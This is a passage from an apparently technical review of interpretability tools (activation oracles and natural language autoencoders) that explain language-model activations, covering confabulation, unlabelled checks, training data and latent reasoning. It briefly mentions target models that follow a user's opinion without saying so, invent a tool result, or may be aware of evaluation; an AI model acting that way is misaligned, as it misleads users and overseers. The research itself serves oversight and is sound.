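All the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, they diverged, although the reconstruction kept improving.

| What the NLA has to reveal | Source of the correct answer | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word of a Taboo model | Fine-tuning | Improves for most of training |
| Concept injected by steering | Added by the researchers | Improves for most of training |
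| Method used to solve a maths problem | Judge's view of what is plausible | Declines |
| Period in which a book was written | Known dates | Declines |
| Age of a blogger | Known ages | Stays flat |
| Whether a hint caused an error | Rerun without the hint | Stays flat |

The two that keep improving are those where researchers planted a concept in the model. For ordinary text and reasoning, the extra training either didn't help or made results worse. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some of the missing information isn't in the activations, and that some is there but contributes too little to the reconstruction to stay in the description. The maths result is the hardest to interpret, because a verbaliser that recovered the topic of a problem could name a plausible method without reading how the model solved it.

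Lin and Chanin (2026) tried a shift to a different kind of vector in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog. They gave SAE features to an NLA that had learned only from whole activations. It produced passable explanations for some of them, which they call a very unscientific observation. In the reverse direction, when they gave the reconstructor an ordinary label for a feature, the vector it produced was almost never close to the feature. Unlike Li and colleagues, they didn't measure the quality of the explanations systematically.

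Karvonen and colleagues ran the largest test on ordinary behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* They collected surprising replies by language models to real users and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted from the original transcript whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It could call an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE up to five times, and each NLA call could explain up to 32 activations.

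None of the three tools improved the predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The NLA's explanations almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly described the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

The predicting agent was much more capable than either target model, so it may have inferred from the transcript most of what the tools could provide. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The tests covered only two open models, and NLAs for larger models might do better. The researchers leave open whether activations lack information about causes or current tools fail to extract it.

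## Warning signs that need no labels

Karvonen and colleagues could tell that the tools didn't improve predictions because they had rerun the edited prompts and knew the results. For a new kind of internal state, an investigator may have no results to compare with, but can still repeat the question, change the activation, or measure how well the activation can be rebuilt from a description. These checks can give reason to distrust an explanation, but they can't show that it is true.

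### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an activation oracle can give different answers to the same question. Bauer and colleagues used this disagreement to filter an oracle's guesses at the secret words of Taboo models. They sampled ten answers for each item and kept the item only if at least eight agreed. The filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items.

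Correct answers that passed the filter make up about 18% of all items (0.194 × 0.943). If the unfiltered score covers the same items, the filter also removed roughly three in five correct answers.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested agreement between repeated answers on Taboo, using four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle answered each question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer was its confidence score. At the default sampling temperature, this score separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. When the oracles were asked to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, the AUROCs were only 0.40 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time.

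Agreement depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, so 80% agreement doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle was right about 22% of the time at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.5, but the average gap between its agreement and its accuracy was 0.61 at the lower temperature and 0.05 at the higher one. Torrielli and colleagues could choose a good temperature with five labelled secret words. Without any labels, agreement is still useful for deciding which answers to examine first.

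Corrections based on labels don't always work on new words. For Qwen3-8B, three of four standard corrections fitted to ten secret words raised the average gap on the other ten from 0.061 to about 0.094, but for Qwen3.6-27B, the same corrections reduced it from 0.145 to below 0.02.

Agreement between samples works on Taboo because the oracle's wrong answers tend to vary more than its correct ones. On other tasks, the samples may all give the same wrong answer, as when the oracle in the earlier test returned "10" for every arithmetic problem.

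Checking whether an oracle's repeated answers agree can reveal random errors, but not a bias that all the samples share. Suppose an oracle answers a question ten times, each time picking one of five wrong numbers at random. At least eight of the answers will agree only about 0.04% of the time. If a bias instead makes it answer "10" with 95% probability, at least eight will agree 98.8% of the time.

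Rewording the question reveals some shared biases. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle answered "10" when asked about the number the model was about to produce. Asked a second question about the planned answer, it said "12" for two of the same problems and "123456789" for another. These contradictions were visible without knowing the correct answers. However, wording can also affect an oracle that does use the activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering oracles, simple rewordings shifted their scores by about 10% in either direction.

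For questions with two options, an investigator can also swap the order. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the target model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, then asked again with the options reversed. Averaging the results cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but not a preference for the word "evaluation".

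Varying the strength of the injected activation is less useful. Torrielli and colleagues tried five strengths and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.76 for three oracles and 0.50 for the fourth. An oracle that ignores the activation would pass this test perfectly, because it would give the same answer at every strength.

If the investigator can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works better than any of these checks. With a list of the 20 secret words, the oracles' accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and the AUROC was at least 0.92. But this method always picks an answer from the list, even when the true answer isn't on it. For a new computation, it's possible that nobody knows what to put on the list.

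### Repeated claims and general claims

An NLA's description contains several claims, some of which may be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of various texts, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims and check them against the text. Claims from the final token's description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. Claims about a text's theme were also right more often than claims about specific details, so the researchers look mainly for repeated themes when they read NLA explanations.

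*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the theme is right and the details are wrong. In the text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The theme of someone's real name repeats, but the names conflict, which a reader can notice without seeing the text.

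When the same claim recurs in descriptions of neighbouring activations, the repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the descriptions aren't independent. The activations contain much of the same information, and the same explainer can make the same mistake on each of them.

Discarding claims that appear only once can also remove the most important one. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions of Taboo models mention the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. They also found that when a tool was broken and the target model made up a result, descriptions from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to mention the made-up result. Repetition is therefore a better guide to states that last for many tokens than to brief ones.

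General claims are safer partly because they convey less. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measures how informative a claim $c$ is by

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it scores 0. A claim that is true of one activation in a thousand scores 6.9. An investigator who trusts only very general claims will make few mistakes but may learn nothing useful.

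The results on repetition and generality apply only to claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they didn't test claims about the target model's thinking, which an investigator can't check by reading the text.

### Deleting a claim

An NLA's reconstructor offers another way to test a claim. The investigator removes the claim from the description and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the full description, $z_{-c}$ the description without claim $c$, and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

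$$\Delta_c = \|h - R(z_{-c})\|^2 - \|h - R(z)\|^2$$

A large positive value means the claim helped to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, and the results for individual descriptions were noisy. They consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

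Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B could detect a false claim. Another language model altered one claim in each description. In a test with 35 conversations, the original description gave a better reconstruction than the altered one only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval included the 50% expected from chance. When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the original gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons.

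A single claim is hard to check because a false one barely increases the reconstruction error. The reconstructions already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees, and the false claim added an average of 0.06 degrees, which raises the squared error by only about half a percent.

The experiment may make the reconstructor look worse than it is, because Denamganaï treated the original descriptions as true. Lek and colleagues checked a released NLA for the same model and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the NLA's claims. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case we shouldn't expect the original to do better than the edited version. The 92.6% figure is hard to interpret, though, because a claim can lack support in the text and still be true of the model's internal state.

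Deleting a true claim may also make no difference, even with an ideal reconstructor. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, so the description doesn't help the reconstructor choose a single best guess. For activations of length one, the lowest expected error is

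$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is now the average of all activations that fit the description. This average is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error is 2 in both cases. The deletion test would wrongly suggest that the word carries no information.

### Running the explainer without an activation

An investigator can test whether an answer depends on the activation by asking the same question with nothing injected. If the answer stays the same, the explainer could have produced it from the question and its own knowledge. The oracle in the earlier censorship test failed this check because it did no worse without activations.

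One can work out the result of this control on Taboo in advance. Without activations, the oracle receives the same input whatever the secret word is. If it always gives the same answer, it can be right for at most one of the 20 words, or 5%. All four oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested scored above 5%, so the activations must have contributed to their scores.

The control, with nothing injected, would expose the arithmetic bias if the oracle still answered "10". But activations from any maths problem might trigger the bias. The oracle could then give a different answer in the control and seem to pass. Injecting an activation from another problem would be a better test. Bauer and colleagues call this a swap test, which checks whether the answer changes when the activation comes from a meaningfully different context. They included it among the criteria for a round of reinforcement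 learning, which improved some of the oracle's scores and lowered others.

If the answer changes, the explainer is using something in the activation, but not necessarily the target model's conclusion. The explainer that placed the invented Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan had recovered his name and guessed his country. It would probably pass both tests, because the name would be missing in the empty run and different after a swap. An explainer that relies on text inversion would pass for the same reason.

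An explainer's answer can still be correct if it stays the same when the activation changes. The explainer and the target model may have learned the same fact, or the same answer may be correct for both activations. In those cases, the answer can be correct without being evidence about the activation.

### Distance and reconstruction error as alarms

An investigator could also ask whether the activation itself is unfamiliar. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

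$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training activations vary in each direction. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. An activation 5 units from the average along the first axis has a distance of 0.5, while one 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5.

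The investigator must measure this distance before injecting the activation into the oracle, because injection discards the activation's length. An activation ten times longer than any in the training set would be an obvious outlier before injection, but would look ordinary afterward if its direction were familiar. An NLA's reconstruction error can't reveal an unusual length either, for the same reason.

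The other possible warning sign is an NLA's reconstruction error on the single activation. Oracles have no reconstructor, but an investigator could run an SAE on the same activation and use its reconstruction error instead. Unfamiliar inputs often raise an SAE's error.

None of the explainer studies discussed here tests whether distance or the error on a single activation predicts a false explanation. Li and colleagues' results suggest that distance alone won't be enough. The distance between their training features and the whole activations they tested was the same for every explainer, yet Llama-3.1-8B described the activations much better than Qwen3-8B did.

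Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an explanation is reliable. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models and combined the rate of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects into a single index. This index rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training. The two studies disagree about whether confabulation gets worse, but neither found that false claims decreased as reconstruction improved.

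Those comparisons are between stages of training, so they don't show whether a finished NLA is less reliable on activations with unusually high errors. Researchers could test this by grouping its descriptions by error and checking the claims about the text in each group.

Both alarms would probably fail to go off when a familiar direction takes on a new meaning. In the earlier example, fine-tuning gives Gemma's direction for gold a new use. The activation could stay close to the training data, and an NLA might rebuild it well from the description "the text mentions gold", even though that description is false.

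### Combining the checks

Passing several checks is stronger evidence than passing one only if the checks can reveal different errors. The oracle that always answers "10" would pass both the agreement test and the injection-strength test, but swapping in an activation from another problem would reveal its bias.

| Failure | Checks that can reveal it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | Agreement among samples, plus repetition across tokens for NLAs | A wrong answer that the explainer gives every time |
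| The same answer for every state | A run without activations, plus a swap test | A bias that changes with the topic |
| A preference for certain wording or options | Rewording the question, plus swapping the options | A bias that survives every wording tried |
| An answer from the explainer's own knowledge | A run without activations, plus a swap test | Knowledge prompted by a name or topic recovered from the activation |
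| One false detail in a good description | Repetition across tokens, plus claim deletion, though both are weak | A plausible detail that recurs |
| An activation unlike the training data | Distance before injection, plus reconstruction error, though both are untested on explainers | A familiar direction with a new meaning |
| Text inversion | None of these checks, but a comparison with a model that reads only the text can help | Cases in which the text and the computation suggest the same answer |

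## How much fresh ground truth a new computation needs

A new computation always needs fresh labels for checking explanations, because checks without labels can cast doubt on an explanation but can't confirm it. It may also need fresh training labels, depending on how much of the explainer's old training carries over. Several groups have varied the training data, and their results give some idea of how much does.

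### Adding variety

Karvonen and colleagues built up the training data of their activation oracles in stages, starting with questions about an assistant's instructions, then adding yes/no questions about texts, and finally adding the task of predicting nearby words. They compared the oracles from each stage, along with an untrained model, on twelve combinations of target model and task. The full mixture gave the best score in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

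Each stage added both more examples and more variety, so a further comparison on Qwen3-8B held the number of examples fixed. One oracle trained on 400,000 questions about instructions and texts. Another trained on 160,000 of these questions and 240,000 word-prediction examples, and it did better on most measures. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

Word-prediction examples need no manual labelling, because the text supplies the answers. Replacing 240,000 labelled questions with these examples improved the oracle. On Qwen3-8B, the added data also brought large gains on Taboo and on the invented people, where the answer isn't in the text, so text inversion can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The oracle got better at reading activations from fine-tuned models without anyone labelling such activations for training.

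The benefit varies between models. For Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions was already about as good at finding secrets as the best earlier interpretability methods. But its accuracy was sensitive to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). On Gemma, it identified the user's gender 91% of the time at the best learning rate and only 65% at the next best. The oracle trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to this setting. This matters for a new computation because, without labels, nobody can tell which learning rate works best.

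More labels may not help if they describe a different kind of state. Karvonen and colleagues added 45,000 feature descriptions, which cost about $1,000 to generate, but these did little to improve results on the tests with fine-tuned models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLA training as preparation for question answering. They took the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA data. All four became better oracles than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the same questions without this preparation. But a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation, was often just as good and took less compute. Further reinforcement learning of the NLA sometimes made the resulting oracle worse.

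The simpler preparation could also go wrong. On a test about hints in a chain of thought, the oracles prepared with two or three million examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text, a plain case of text inversion. The labelled questions that followed weren't enough to undo this.

### Writing better questions

Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions. They suspect that many LatentQA questions have answers that are hard to retrieve from the supplied activations, which would teach an oracle to guess. To create the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a chain of thought from the target model, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the first part ends midway through a calculation, the question might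 ask how the model will check the result.

Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance level. The full recipe reached 0.435 and improved results on most of the benchmark's tasks, so the new questions account for about a third of the gain. The other changes were to train on the target model's own text, read five neighbouring layers instead of one, and inject activations more strongly. None of these required anyone to write new answers. The split is approximate because the new questions are also based on the target's own text, so the changes overlap.

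These labels are closer to the target's computation than LatentQA's, but Sonnet 4.6 writes them without seeing any activations, so it has to infer from the text what the target probably represented at the cut. If a label names the method the target uses to check its result, but the target hadn't yet selected a method at the cut, the label would train the oracle to predict the method instead of reading it from the activations.

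Bauer and colleagues also tried the most direct approach, collecting labels for a few hard tasks and training the oracle on them. The oracle consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The probes may already have extracted everything the activations contain, so a tie doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the oracle. But someone with enough training labels for one property could train a probe instead, which is simpler. An explainer is worth the extra effort if it can also answer questions that nobody has labelled.

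Narrow training can make an oracle worse at other tasks. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle on one group of tasks after another, it forgot tasks outside the current group. They recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. A researcher who collects labels for a new computation should therefore mix them with the old data.

### Learning the results of experiments

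The answers in all these training sets come from texts or feature descriptions. Li and colleagues also trained explainers on the results of activation patching and hint removal experiments on the target model.

Each patching prompt is a phrase such as "Rome is the capital of" followed by a list of possible answers. The swapped-in activations come from a matching prompt, such as one about Paris. To make the answer change often enough, the researchers average these activations over a block of nine layers and insert the average into every layer of that block. The explainer receives the original prompt, the inserted activation and its location, and has to predict whether the answer changes and what it will be.

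In the hint experiment, the explainer predicts whether removing a line such as "Hint: The answer is B" changes the target's answer and, if so, what the new answer is. The table shows how often the explainer got both parts right.

| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the inserted activation | 59.9% | – |
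| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, but little of it came from reading activations. An explainer that never saw the inserted activation predicted 59.9% of the patching results, only four percentage points less than the one that did.

The location of the patch seems to explain much of this. Li and colleagues balanced the data so that the answer changed about half the time overall, but the balance doesn't hold at each location. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, patching the last token of the subject (such as "Rome") changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases in the first quarter of the layers, but in only 21 of 77 in the last quarter. Their published counts imply that an explainer that considered only the location and the text of the prompt would score about 74 on their measure of predicting whether the answer changes. The Llama explainer trained without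 activations scored 73.9, and the one trained with them scored 77.5.

This doesn't prove that the explainers learned such a rule, but they needed little more than that to predict the labels. Even correct labels from a real experiment can therefore be predicted with a shortcut. Training a second explainer without activations revealed the shortcut here. Testing the explainers on more labels from the same experiment wouldn't have revealed it, because the test cases follow the same pattern as the training cases.

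The explainer in the hint experiment receives only the question and the hint, with no activations. Since it is a copy of the target, it may be able to answer the question as if the hint weren't there. This skill is useful, and the untrained model lacks it. Untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed the answer in 929 of the 1,395 test cases. But because the explainer predicts from text, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an explainer can read an unfamiliar state.

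Neither experiment needed many training labels. The hint explainers trained on 12,642 examples, and the patching set for Llama has about 13,500. That many labels are easy to get when a program can run the experiments.

### Questions of a kind not used in training

Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question and did not report testing any of them on another kind. If an explainer trained on patching results could also predict the effect of removing a hint, that would suggest it had learned something general about causes inside the model.

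Activation oracles have had some success with new kinds of questions, such as what a model's Taboo word is. They have done worse on questions about what an experiment would show, such as whether a model's conclusion would have changed if the user had not given an opinion. Neither activation oracles nor NLAs helped predict the effect of editing a prompt.

The trained hint explainer's 83.4% looks much better, but its test prompts follow the same template as its training prompts, whereas those tests of oracles and NLAs used varied situations, so the comparison can't show how much training on experimental results would help with causal questions in general. A direct test would add experimental results to an oracle's usual training mixture, then ask it about a kind of experiment left out of training. There is little evidence so far that an explainer trained on facts about text can predict causes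 without labels for causal questions.

### What a small budget buys

Li and colleagues also measured how performance grows with the number of feature descriptions. With 1,024 descriptions per layer, or about 32,000 over the 31 layers, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. That is 0.8% of the roughly four million descriptions available. (An appendix gives lower totals, but the 0.8% is consistent only with 131,000 features per layer.)

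These percentages make the small budget look better than it is, because the untrained method, SelfIE, also scores well. The table's scores for 32,000 labels are the reported percentages multiplied by the final scores.

| Measure | SelfIE, no labels | About 32,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the catalogue's descriptions | 40.1 | 54 | 76.2 |
| Simulator score, features | 36.4 | 36 | 45.1 |
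| Simulator score, whole activations | 43.3 | 44 | 49.7 |
| Simulator score, differences | 21.0 | 26 | 32.0 |

With 32,000 labels, the explainer roughly matches SelfIE, which needs no labels, on two of the four measures. On the other two, it achieves a little under half of the improvement it achieves with all the labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained explainer, since the SelfIE figures are for the best of five attempts. Even so, an explainer can reach "80% of final performance" while barely improving on SelfIE.

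The number of labels needed also depends on how similar the explainer is to the target. With the same 32,000 labels, Qwen3-8B reached only 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were themselves lower. A researcher who can start from a copy of the target should therefore need fewer labels. For a skill added by fine-tuning, this suggests starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model, although oracles built from models with an unwanted behaviour have had trouble identifying that behaviour.

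Karvonen and colleagues paid about two cents per description. At that price, 32,000 labels would cost about $700 and the full set about $90,000. Checking performance would cost much less. Li and colleagues used 1,550 held-out features to measure performance on features with a standard error of about one point, and descriptions of that many features would cost about $35.

These figures don't show how many labels a new computation would need, because the test features come from the same collection as the training features and the same procedure labelled both. A computation that resembles familiar ones might need fewer labels, and one that stores its results in an unfamiliar form might need many more. A researcher could find out without a full training run, because Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their tests after about 10% of training. The researcher could train on a small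 batch of new labels, test on labels held back from that batch, and collect more only if the score rises.

### Where the answers can come from

The resources needed to get a label matter less if the label is about the wrong thing. Sources of ground truth differ in which facts they can establish and which errors they tend to introduce.

| Source | What it can establish | Main cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
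| Interventions | Whether changing a state or an input changes the output | Matched prompts and several runs per label | The altered state may never occur in normal use |
| Planted behaviours | A fact or habit the researchers chose | Fine-tuning a model for each secret | The secret may leave an unusually strong trace |
| Later output | What the model goes on to write | Almost none if the model writes out its reasoning | Leaves out whatever the model doesn't write |
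| Compiled programs | Each step of the computation | Writing the programs | The models are very unlike language models |

Interventions are the only source in the table that tests causes directly in an ordinary model, but they don't produce descriptions. If patching an activation changes "Italy" to "France", the activation could carry the city, the country or the word "France", and someone has to design further experiments to tell these apart. The patching experiment by Li and colleagues also puts the same averaged vector into nine layers at once, which raises another doubt because this never happens in a normal run.

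Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what the model learned, but not whether it is using what it learned at a particular token. An explainer would therefore still get credit for naming the behaviour when the activation doesn't contain it.

For ordinary reasoning, the model's later output is the easiest source of ground truth to collect, which is why Bauer and colleagues use it for their questions. It works well for plans that the model carries out in writing, but poorly for influences the model doesn't mention. For example, the output of the models that followed a user's opinion without saying so would supply thousands of misleading labels.

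Compiled programs avoid the uncertainty about what happens inside the model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a standard transformer. The paper's programs count how often tokens occur, sort lists and check whether parentheses match. Because the compiler determines the model's structure, a researcher can look up what each part computes. If an explainer's output describes a state as a running count but the program stores a sorted position there, the explanation is wrong.

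However, such a model performs one small task and can't hold a conversation, so it can't be turned into its own explainer. A separate language model would have to learn to read its activations, and explainers that differ from their targets have done worst on unfamiliar vectors. Success on compiled programs would also be weak evidence that an explainer can read a language model's states, which mix a dozen kinds of information.

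Two later papers try to get readable programs from models that learn from data. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains a modified transformer under constraints that let software convert it into a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from trained transformers, using a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. It finds that models that can handle longer inputs than they trained on often implement simple programs. Each of these models was trained on a single synthetic task, and the paper does not establish whether the same is true of language models. Compiled and extracted programs are therefore better suited to checking a method than to training an explainer for a large model.

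Where possible, the labels used to check an explainer should therefore come from a different source than the labels used to train it. If an explainer trained on the model's later output has only learned to guess what the model will write, a few hundred interventions on the model's internal state could reveal this, because the guesses won't always match what happens when that state changes.

### Models that reason in vectors

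An ordinary reasoning model chooses a word at every step, and that word becomes part of its next input. A latent reasoning model skips the choice and feeds its internal vector straight back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_t = F(E(x), e_{1:t}), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $E(x)$ holds the vectors for the words of the prompt, $e_{1:t}$ holds the vectors fed back so far, and $F$ is the transformer. At the last position, $F$ outputs the vector $h_t$, called a latent thought. The function $g$ either passes $h_t$ on unchanged or applies a learned transformation to it. After a fixed number of these steps, the model writes its answer in words.

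*Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that such vectors have no inherent textual interpretation and leave no readable trace of the reasoning, so explainers would be especially useful here, but labels are also especially hard to get. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, a thought is never reduced to a single word and can in principle represent several next steps at once. If it does, a training label that names one move would be incomplete even if the model went on to play that move.

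Most of the easy methods for producing labels fail on a latent model. Bauer and colleagues' questions need the second half of the reasoning to be written out, but the only text after a latent model's thoughts is the answer. NLAs can still train on reconstruction, but their warm start uses summaries of the text up to the activation. That text is the same for every latent thought, so the summaries couldn't teach the verbaliser to tell the thoughts apart.

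Training latent models can supply provisional labels. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* examines two kinds of model, COCONUT and CODI. COCONUT learns in stages as vectors gradually replace segments of written reasoning, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. In both cases, researchers could pair the written steps with the vectors, but the pairing is a guess because the model may not store a step where its text used to be. In the set-up of *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), training rewards only the visible text, such as the answer, so nothing directly requires a vector to hold a particular step.

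*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) instead makes explanation part of the target model's training, with one loss for the answer and another for a written chain of thought, both calculated from the latent thoughts. This could make the thoughts easier to put into words. But because the training label is written reasoning, the model could learn to produce a plausible derivation that differs from the one it used. The method also doesn't help with a latent model that someone else has already trained differently.

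Researchers can still intervene on a latent thought by replacing it, as they can with any other activation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* compares latent thoughts with representations of written reasoning, then manipulates the thoughts to see whether the output changes predictably.

A researcher could use such a manipulation to check an explainer. In an invented example, a model is solving (3 × 4) + 5, and the explainer reports that one of the model's thoughts holds the product, 12. The researcher replaces that thought with the one at the same position from a run on (3 × 6) + 7.

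| What the thought contributes | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The product | 18 + 5 = 23 |
| The final answer | 25 |
| Nothing the model uses | 17 |

Only an answer of 23 supports the explainer. The test requires predicting the answer each possibility would produce, but not knowing beforehand how the vector stores a number. By the earlier calculation, 185 such checks would measure the explainer's accuracy to within ten percentage points. Each check takes two normal runs and one altered run, for a total of 555 short runs. The result would apply only to this kind of claim about this kind of problem. A thought that held several things at once could also produce some other answer.

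An answer of 17 is a real possibility. The subtitle of *The Weight of Silence* is "a causal case for weights over the scratchpad", which contrasts with the common view that the model uses its thoughts as it works. If the thoughts matter little in some models, an explainer could describe a sensible plan that matches the correct solution and still be wrong about the model. Checking the description against written solutions would then wrongly mark it as correct.

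Bauer and colleagues expect activation oracles to be particularly valuable for latent reasoning models but didn't test one on such a model. There appears to be no published test of an activation oracle or an NLA on latent thoughts. A first test wouldn't need new training labels, because researchers could train an oracle on a latent model's activations over ordinary text. They could then ask it about the latent thoughts and compare its answers with the results of swaps.
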